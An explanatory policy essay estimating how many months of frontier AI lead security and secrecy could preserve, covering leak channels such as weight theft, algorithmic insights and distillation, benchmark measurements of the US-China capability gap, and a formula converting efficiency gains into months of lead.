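# How Many Months of Frontier AI Lead Security and Secrecy Could Preserve

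## What a lead in months is and how it can leak

A frontier lab is a company whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Followers are developers, foreign or domestic, whose best models match what a frontier lab could do some months earlier. The lead, or gap, is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the frontier lab Anthropic, puts American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Part of the leader's advantage leaks. Thieves can copy a finished model, researchers carry methods from one employer to the next, and customers can use a model's answers to train another model. How much further ahead would a frontier lab be if it kept everything secret?

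### What goes into a model and what can get out

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), names three main inputs to a modern AI system: compute (the computing power needed to train, test and run models), data and algorithms. Training starts with a network of more or less random numbers. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, feeding the network text and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems, partly using examples and ratings from people or other models. Staff choose the data, design the network and run experiments to find out which methods work. The result is a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

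That file is the first channel through which a leader's advantage can reach a follower. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, says the file probably takes up several terabytes for today's leading models. She calls copying it "non-trivial but possible". A thief gets the model's abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars behind them, and can modify the model afterwards. Some developers release the file themselves, making the model "open-weight", so anyone may download, run and alter it without learning how its makers trained it. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

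Those methods, called algorithmic insights, are the second channel. They are the techniques and know-how that let a developer get more capability from the same compute, such as the design of the network, the order of the training steps, ways of cleaning data, and tricks for running a finished model cheaply. Toner observes that a sentence or two from an internal message may be enough to convey an insight, and that researchers often carry insights in their heads from one employer or country to another.

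Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to show how stealing insights differs from stealing weights. Someone who had stolen the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model they trained later. Insights help a thief build a series of frontier models, while stolen weights provide only one. But the thief needs compute, data and engineers to use the insights, so the same stolen document could be worth a great deal to a large Chinese technology company and almost nothing to a small start-up.

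The third channel is the product itself. Frontier labs sell access through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model without holding its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and academics use distillation for research. A follower can do it too, by sending a frontier model large numbers of requests and training on the answers. This lets the follower speed up or skip some phases of its work, but Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a whole model. The follower still needs its own training process to make use of the answers.

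Products reveal information even to people who never train on their outputs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. A rival who sees that an approach works no longer has to wonder whether to fund it. However, none of the three channels gives a follower more chips, so a follower short of compute would still be short of it.

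### Months preserved

The value of closing a channel is a difference between two leads on the same date:

months preserved = lead with the channel closed − lead with the channel open

Only one of these leads ever exists, because the lab either leaves the channel open or closes it. Nobody can observe how far behind the follower would have been in the other case.

The observed gap is not enough to work out how many months of lead a lab would preserve by restricting access, as an invented example shows. Suppose a frontier lab is six months ahead of two followers, Alder and Birch. Alder depends on the lab's outputs for most of its training data. Birch buys the same outputs but could make nearly as good data itself. The lab then stops selling to both. A year later Alder is thirteen months behind and Birch seven, whereas both would have stayed six months behind if the sales had continued. Stopping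 sales therefore preserved seven months against Alder and one against Birch, even though both started with the same gap.

Comparing the gap before and after the closure also doesn't show how many months the closure preserved. Suppose the government tightened chip exports that year too, and that this alone would have pushed Alder back to ten months. Then the lab's decision preserved only three months, even though the gap grew by seven. A figure for months preserved also means little without a date, because a follower that makes no progress at all falls behind by one month per month. After a year, no measure could have put Alder more than eighteen months behind.

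The actual dispute over Chinese labs has the same structure. Anthropic says these labs are close to the frontier because of talent, loopholes in American chip controls and large-scale distillation. Toner agrees that distillation helps, but thinks it unlikely to be the main reason and finds that public information does not show how much it contributes. Both accounts fit a gap of several months, but they imply quite different gains from stopping distillation. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of how much each factor matters, because it competes with these labs and campaigns for the chip controls.

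Followers would also advance if every channel were shut. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND study, starts from the premise that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Hardware improves without leaks, and followers discover some of the better algorithms themselves. So the lead under total secrecy is finite, and estimating it means estimating how fast followers would advance on their own. Few people have tried to do this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who catalogue 44 ways of stealing or leaking insights, explicitly decline to quantify the effect of stealing any particular insight.

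### Security and secrecy

"Keeping everything secret" conflates two policies, security and secrecy. Security means stopping people from taking what a lab has not offered them. Secrecy is a lab's choice not to publish, release or sell. Each channel through which a lead can leak has both security and secrecy measures.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Security measure | Secrecy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
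| Weights | A finished model | Prevent theft of the file | Do not offer the file for download |
| Algorithmic insights | Better ways to build models | Vet staff and limit who knows what | Do not publish methods |
| Outputs | Training data | Find and block accounts that distil | Do not sell access, or sell it only to chosen customers |

The difference between security and secrecy may not matter to the follower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he did not want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or by release. The difference matters a good deal to the leader, because security is expensive and inconvenient, while secrecy can mean turning customers away. Anthropic practised secrecy when it released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, because a follower outside the group could not buy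 the outputs, however well or badly the weights were secured. Distillation is harder to classify, because the lab sells the outputs willingly and the buyer then breaks the terms of the sale.

A lab can also have one policy without the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would combine strong security for the weights with almost no secrecy about the rest. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* sets out intermediate arrangements for a deal between the United States and China. Under one of them, researchers and computers sit inside a guarded boundary. The only things that may leave are partly redacted reports, weights bound for the data centres that serve users, and the researchers themselves. There is also a stricter version, because researchers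 who come and go would almost certainly carry most of the algorithmic secrets out in their heads.

A lab can protect its lead without keeping everything secret. Toner lists information that governments and the public could use: results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions sufficient, and how far AI already does its research. Very little of this would help a rival build a model, unlike training recipes, full datasets and weights. If a lab already withheld those, also withholding the information Toner lists would probably add few months to its lead.

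### Spending a lead

The number of months matters most to a developer that wants to slow down. Testing a model, finding out why it misbehaves and fixing the fault before building the next one all take time, and a leader can do this without being overtaken only while its lead lasts. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, calls this "burning a lead". He contrasts it with dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down knowing that others will pass it. The main attraction of burning a lead is that it needs nobody else's consent. But Carlsmith points out that the leader has only as much time as its lead provides, which may be short if everyone is racing, even if they are racing to get a lead they can burn.

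Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making sure its own systems were safe. A country can get ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back. Amodei thought some acceleration was necessary but saw that it leaves less time for care, and he preferred to hold China back with export controls on chips. The same argument applies to closing leaks, which also holds followers back. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". As an alternative, he proposed lengthening the lead by denying autocracies chips for a few years, so that democracies could "spend" the resulting buffer on building more carefully.

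A six-month lead does not necessarily allow a six-month pause. The lead measures how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. If the leader stops, the pause can last only until the follower catches up, and a follower that already knows which approaches work may do that in less than six months.

Anthropic's commitments now depend on the competition. In 2023 it promised to delay potentially dangerous development. In February 2026, as The Edge Singapore reported, it dropped that promise for cases where it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy reserves some commitments for when Anthropic can be confident that other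 relevant developers are following the same rules.

The value of a few extra months depends on the plan they are used for. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) groups strategies by how much time each would have to address the risk of AI systems pursuing unintended goals. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, a US government effort one to three years, and a leading company acting with its own lead two to nine months. Three additional months would more than double the shortest company lead but add only 2.5% to ten years.

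Advocates of international coordination doubt that anyone should rely on a lead. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want a "verified slowdown" among the major powers, according to Axios. The think tank IFP records that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei objects that no meaningful mechanism exists to enforce such a deal on authoritarian states.

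Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be less hopeless than that. In his toy model, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country rushes to superintelligence, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Rushing while the rival holds back therefore adds 40 points of risk, so holding back can be the better choice for each side if the other does too. The percentages are invented, and a government that does not believe in the danger would ignore them. Both a leader relying on its lead and the parties to a verified slowdown have reason to guard the weights, but the leader also has reason to hide its methods, while the parties to a slowdown have to show each other enough to prove that they are complying.

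### Foreign and domestic followers

Whether the closest follower is domestic or foreign also matters. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, whereas nothing comparable binds the United States and China. Legislation could therefore let a leader and its domestic rivals slow down together. The same distinction appears in Anthropic's security recommendations, which would not require developers under a credible common safety regime to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

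Many measures stop only one kind of follower. Chip export controls and bans on API customers in particular countries don't affect domestic rivals. Keeping a method unpublished affects both foreign and domestic rivals, although a domestic rival may still hire the person who invented it.

Suppose a lab is two months ahead of a domestic rival and eight months ahead of a foreign one, and both advance along the same path at the pace the lab did. If the lab pauses alone for four months, it ends up two months behind the domestic rival and four months ahead of the foreign one. Even if other measures put the foreign rival fourteen months behind instead of eight, the lab can still pause alone for only two months before the domestic rival catches up. It can use the rest of its lead over the foreign rival only if something holds the domestic rival back as well.

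## How far behind the followers are now

Measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models six weeks to ten months behind the best American ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Amazon and Google also offer open-weight models, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. Much of the variation in these estimates comes from the choice of tests, and some from what each analyst counts as the start and end of a gap.

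### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Few benchmarks stay useful for long, because models soon solve nearly everything in them, so tracking a gap over several years means joining many benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. The simplest version has one equation:

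probability that model *i* solves task *j* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Epoch works with whole benchmarks and adds a number for how steeply scores on each one rise with capability, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A model can get a score without taking every test, so old and new models can be placed on the same scale. The gap is the time between the frontier reaching a score and the follower reaching it.

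On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a shorter average lag for open-weight models, about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The seven-month average also includes the early years, when Chinese labs were further behind.

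The four-month lag corresponded to eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the same gap in points can correspond to different numbers of months.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, measures the gap separately on each of 17 benchmarks instead of on a common scale. The team set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Discarding cases where a missing model would probably have changed the answer left about 110 gaps. Open models were behind by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. The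 gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

This method measures how long a gap had lasted by the time an open model closed it, which can be longer than that model's own lag. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, closed a gap that had lasted around ten months on one private test, but the team accepts that the model itself was less than ten months behind.

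Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, disagree about the trend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and find that open models caught up with the closed model that began each era in half the time it took in the era before. The measured lag depends heavily on how catching up is defined, as with OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. The WeirdML team counts DeepSeek's R1 as reaching several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues found R1 still 12 points behind on their composite score, and did not count o1-preview as matched until DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months.

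### The source of "about eight months"

The often-repeated figure of about eight months comes from a test of one model. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and released the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each field equal weight. V4 matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and concluded that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

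DeepSeek gave a lower figure in its technical report, writing that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 ..." (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*). CAISI calculated that the scores DeepSeek published would make V4 about as capable as American models only two months old.

CAISI's number deserves more weight than DeepSeek's scores because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that DeepSeek could not easily have trained on. But that number covers only V4 in April 2026, and stronger followers have appeared since.

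### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it six months behind. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much the same. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and nearly seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap may have widened again since. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, though it used different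 tests.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a comparison of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

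K3 did worse on other tests. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score that put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found a wide gap but did not estimate it in months. K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Those models also gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while K3 did so in none.

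A follower's measured lag can vary by several months depending on the test. The low figures below come from the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 each to the earliest closed model with the same index score, and scaling01 did a similar calculation for K3.

| Model and release | Artificial Analysis index | Cybersecurity tests | Broad capability score |
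|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months | 5 months or more (AISI) | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months | 4 months (CAISI), 4 to 7 (AISI) | 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | no figure in months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (ECI, preliminary) |

scaling01 argues that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness better than general capability, because agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of its weight.

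The newest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days (about three months) behind the closed frontier. It put Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon had released two days earlier, 177 days (about six months) behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the same two figures, linking them to a measure called Progress Index v1, and adds that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. Even the most favourable recent figure for a Chinese model therefore puts it clearly behind the frontier.

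### The gaps between American labs

The leading American labs are much closer to one another. In spring 2026, by a rough calculation from Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic and Meta were each about two months behind the first lab to reach the same score. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 when it came out on 16 April, a level Google had passed on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on 8 April, a level both OpenAI and Anthropic had passed on 5 February. The differences between these scores are smaller than the uncertainty in them, since Epoch's range for Opus 4.7 alone runs from 153 to 164.

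The order of the leading labs also keeps changing. Google had the highest score in February and OpenAI in March. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out a month before Sol. A frontier lab may therefore have a lead of several months over every Chinese developer but almost none over its closest US competitor.

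### Looking backward and looking forward

All the figures so far measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Kimi K3 shows how much the two gaps can differ.

K3's estimated ECI score was 155.5. By scaling01's estimate, the frontier passed that level between 5 February and 5 March 2026, which gives the backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months on 16 July. But Anthropic had already given selected partners a stronger model on 7 April, Claude Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 estimates at 161. Based on Moonshot's past rate of improvement, scaling01 expected the company to reach 161 on 23 December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview appeared. The trend for Chinese labs as a whole gave a gap of 11 months.

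If both sides advanced at the same steady pace, the two gaps would be equal. They differ when the leader makes a sudden jump, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or when one side speeds up. A leader planning a pause needs the forward-looking gap, but that gap is a forecast. It assumes that the follower will keep improving at its past rate, including whatever part of that rate came from the leader's leaks.

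### Tuning to public tests

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without improving it as much at anything else. Sometimes the questions end up in the training data. More often, perhaps, developers train the model on many tasks that closely resemble the test.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 fit this explanation. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as somewhere between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it also fell behind on PortBench, scoring 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8.

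Amazon (2026) found the sharpest contrast between public and private test results when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro for the launch of Ergo. K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public software engineering benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company keeps out of training data, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon had a reason to feature these private tasks, because it was promoting a rival product that beat K3.1 Pro on them. K3.1 Pro still narrowly beat GPT-5.5, which was six months older, on the private tasks. That result is consistent with a gap of a few months and hard to reconcile with parity.

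Private tests can instead overstate the gap. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which could raise its models' scores. The WeirdML team also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there would lower the scores. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors, and still measured a gap of eight months, so hosting faults cannot be the whole reason for the larger gaps on private tests.

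The size of the gap in ordinary work is less certain. The WeirdML team suspects that it is larger there than on any benchmark, because the big closed labs have more customers and more feedback from real use, but calls this speculation. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on their composite score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model.

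### Release dates

Labs release models at intervals, so a follower's score rarely matches any earlier model's exactly. To measure the gap, an analyst has to compare the score with the nearest model above it, the nearest below it, or a trend line through all of them. Using these three methods on the same scores, scaling01 got gaps of 4.4, 5.3 and 6.1 months for Kimi K3.

The gap also depends on the date of the comparison. A follower is closest on the day it releases a model, and the gap then grows by a month every month until its next release. Most headlines about China catching up date from launch weeks, when the gap is smallest. GLM-5.2 was six months behind by CAISI's measure when it came out, and seven months behind the day before Kimi K3 replaced it as the strongest open model. If a follower released a model every three months, always at the same distance from the frontier, its average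 gap would be a month and a half longer than its gap on launch day.

The leaders now release models more often, which makes their steps smaller. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a frontier model every 51 days in the most recent era, compared with every 213 days in the first.

### Unreleased models

A comparison of public releases counts from the day the leader's customers get a model, although the leader may have been using it for months. Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff had access to a version from 24 February 2026 and selected partners from 7 April, but Anthropic never released it to the public. On 9 June the public got Claude Fable 5, which scored about one ECI point lower and which scaling01 thinks is a smaller version of Mythos Preview. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and found it far ahead of the followers. It scored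 80% on PortBench, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2.

Raschka's comparison can be used to estimate how the delay affects a measured gap. Ergo had reached the level of Fable 5, according to EconoTimes, and K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier than Ergo. So K3.1 Pro had reached Fable 5's level on that index by the time it was announced on 23 October. That took Moonshot at most 4.5 months from Fable 5's release, up to 6.5 months from the day Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, and up to 7.9 months from the day Anthropic's own staff got it. This treats Fable 5 and Mythos Preview as equally capable, which slightly favours the follower.

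Adding the full 3.4 months between the first and last of those figures would overcorrect the gap for most purposes, because followers also finish their models some time before releasing them, and only the difference between the two delays distorts the measured gap. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, compared with the 114 days they estimate between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If they are right, unreleased models make the gap look smaller than it is, but don't explain why it seems to have shrunk.

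Estimates of the gaps between American labs have the same weakness. OpenAI's best public model in April 2026 scored 159.4, below the estimate for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have had a domestic lead that a table of released models would not have shown.

### Starting values for a calculation

Three, six and nine months are reasonable low, middle and high estimates of foreign followers' lag in December 2026. Three months is close to Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro and to Epoch's averages for open-weight models. The Artificial Analysis results are lower still, probably in part because developers can tune models for public tests. Six months fits CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, the trend line for Kimi K3 and, within a month, Epoch's results for cybersecurity. Nine months is in the middle of the range for private benchmarks and close to the forecast of how long Moonshot would need to match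 Mythos Preview. Calculations about a model that the leader is still keeping to itself should start nearer nine months than three.

For a domestic follower the range is zero to two months.

Every one of these values is a lead with the channels open, so any months preserved by closing a channel would come on top.

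## Turning a leaked advantage into months

A stolen training method does not come with a number of months attached. What people can estimate, at least roughly, is how much computing it saves. A follower that needed 300 units of compute to reach some level of capability might need only 100 once it knows the method, which makes it three times as efficient. Most attempts to express a leak in months compare that saving with the speed at which the leader is moving, whether or not they write the formula down:

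value of the leak in months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

Here k is how many times more efficient the leak makes the follower, g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in a year, and ln is the natural logarithm.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a lab doubles its compute and finds methods that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. Efficiency can improve through better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts both as software progress, which it defines as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability.

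Effective compute measures chips and ideas on one scale, so an idea can be converted into an equivalent number of chips and then into months. This assumes that a developer with crude methods and a lot of compute can do the same things as one with good methods and less compute, as long as compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is the same for both.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 16-fold a year, or doubles every three months. The leader has 64 units and the follower has 8. Going from 8 to 64 takes three doublings, so the leader was at the follower's level nine months ago. A leak then makes the follower four times as efficient, which raises its effective compute from 8 units to 32. The follower is now one doubling, or three months, behind, so the leak cut the lead by six months.

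Logarithms do the same job when the numbers are not neat powers of two.

1. In *t* years the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of gᵗ.
2. To find how long it takes to grow by some factor x, solve gᵗ = x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(g) = ln(x), so t = ln(x) / ln(g) years.
3. If the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, its lead is therefore ln(R) / ln(g) years.
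4. The leak multiplies the follower's effective compute by k, and the ratio falls to R/k. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so the new lead is (ln(R) − ln(k)) / ln(g) years.
5. Subtracting the new lead from the old one leaves ln(k) / ln(g) years. Multiplying by 12 gives months.

The result doesn't depend on R, so the leak is worth the same number of months whether the follower was six months behind or twenty, provided it doesn't carry the follower past the leader. The number of months grows with the logarithm of k, so a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth only about twice as many months as a threefold one.

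### How fast methods improve

The growth rate g is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in the efficiency of training methods. The older estimate of efficiency growth comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues summarise it as finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year, usually rounded to three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that the training compute of frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year. Multiplying three by five gives g = 15.

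Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using the technique behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute, they used Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. Among these models, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 units on average. The best models were gaining 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained. Better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, g = 6 × 5 = 30.

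The uncertainty is very large. The three LLaMA generations imply quite different returns to compute, and estimates of the improvement from methods range from none to 50-fold a year. A variant that tracks the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gives ninefold. The frontier's overall rise provides a rough check on the total. On the same scale, the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year from all causes, and e^(0.55/0.168) is about 26. This check also relies on the uncertain 0.168, but it does not require an estimate of how fast training compute has grown.

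Even the full range changes the answer less than one might expect, because g also enters through its logarithm. If methods improve by a factor of 1 to 50 a year and compute contributes another factor of five, g is between 5 and 250. A leak with k = 3 is then worth 8.2 months at the lowest g and 2.4 months at the highest.

Some analysts think the published rates misdescribe what is improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the adoption of a well-tuned transformer (the network design behind today's language models), improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably cut the compute needed for training by less than tenfold in total since 2018. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this on small models. They paired each year's published training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets,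 and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is only about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, so the experiment could easily have missed methods that help only at large scale. The split between data and recipes still matters for leaks, because a departing researcher can remember how to clean a dataset but can't memorize the cleaned dataset itself.

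### Kaplan's statement

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

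The statement ranks methods above training compute but gives no yearly rate for either. It may also describe Anthropic better than its rivals. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). "Most" also allows for exceptions, and the commentator Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also guessed that pretraining methods new in 2026 multiplied effective compute by about three. If that is right, a follower that obtained only those methods would be a real case of k = 3.

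Kaplan's ranking doesn't affect the value of a given k, because the formula uses only the total, g. If methods improved tenfold a year and training compute threefold, g would still be 30. But the ranking does affect how much can leak, because more of the leader's lead can leak when more of its progress comes from methods. Suppose a follower obtained every method the leader had developed in the past six months and could use them all. It would gain 2.4 months if methods improved threefold a year and g was 15, 3.2 months if they improved sixfold and g was 30, and about 4.1 months if they improved tenfold and g was 30.

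### Which growth rate to use

The gaps in the previous section are mostly retrospective. The leader was both adding compute and improving its methods during the months they cover, so g has to include both.

| Gain in the follower's efficiency (k) | g = 3 (methods only) | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 4.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 5 | 17.6 months | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
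| 10 | 25.2 months | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |

The column for g = 3 gives the time the leader's researchers needed to find the saving. That time would equal the loss of lead only if training compute had stopped growing. Thieves who take a year's worth of research gain less than a year on the leader, because the leader also spent that year buying chips, which the thieves did not get.

The growth rate should also come from the period that the gap covers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month on their own scale, where growth rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. If extra compute raised capability as much after the break as before it, g went from about 8 to about 60, and the value of a leak with k = 3 fell from 6.3 months to 3.2. Mowshowitz's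 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated a further doubling of the pace for Anthropic's models, which would cut the value to 1.6 months. For a gap measured in late 2026, g = 30 is therefore a better choice than g = 15, and may still be too low.

Leaks have not necessarily become less harmful. The same efficiency gain still takes the follower just as far up the capability scale, but the leader now covers that distance in less time.

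The derivation for the forward-looking gap, the one that matters for a pause, is the same, except that g is the growth rate of the follower's own effective compute. If that compute grows tenfold a year, a leak with k = 3 brings the follower's arrival forward by 5.7 months, even when the backward-looking gap shrinks by only 3.9 months. The same leak saves a slower follower more time, because that follower would have taken longer to make up the difference unaided.

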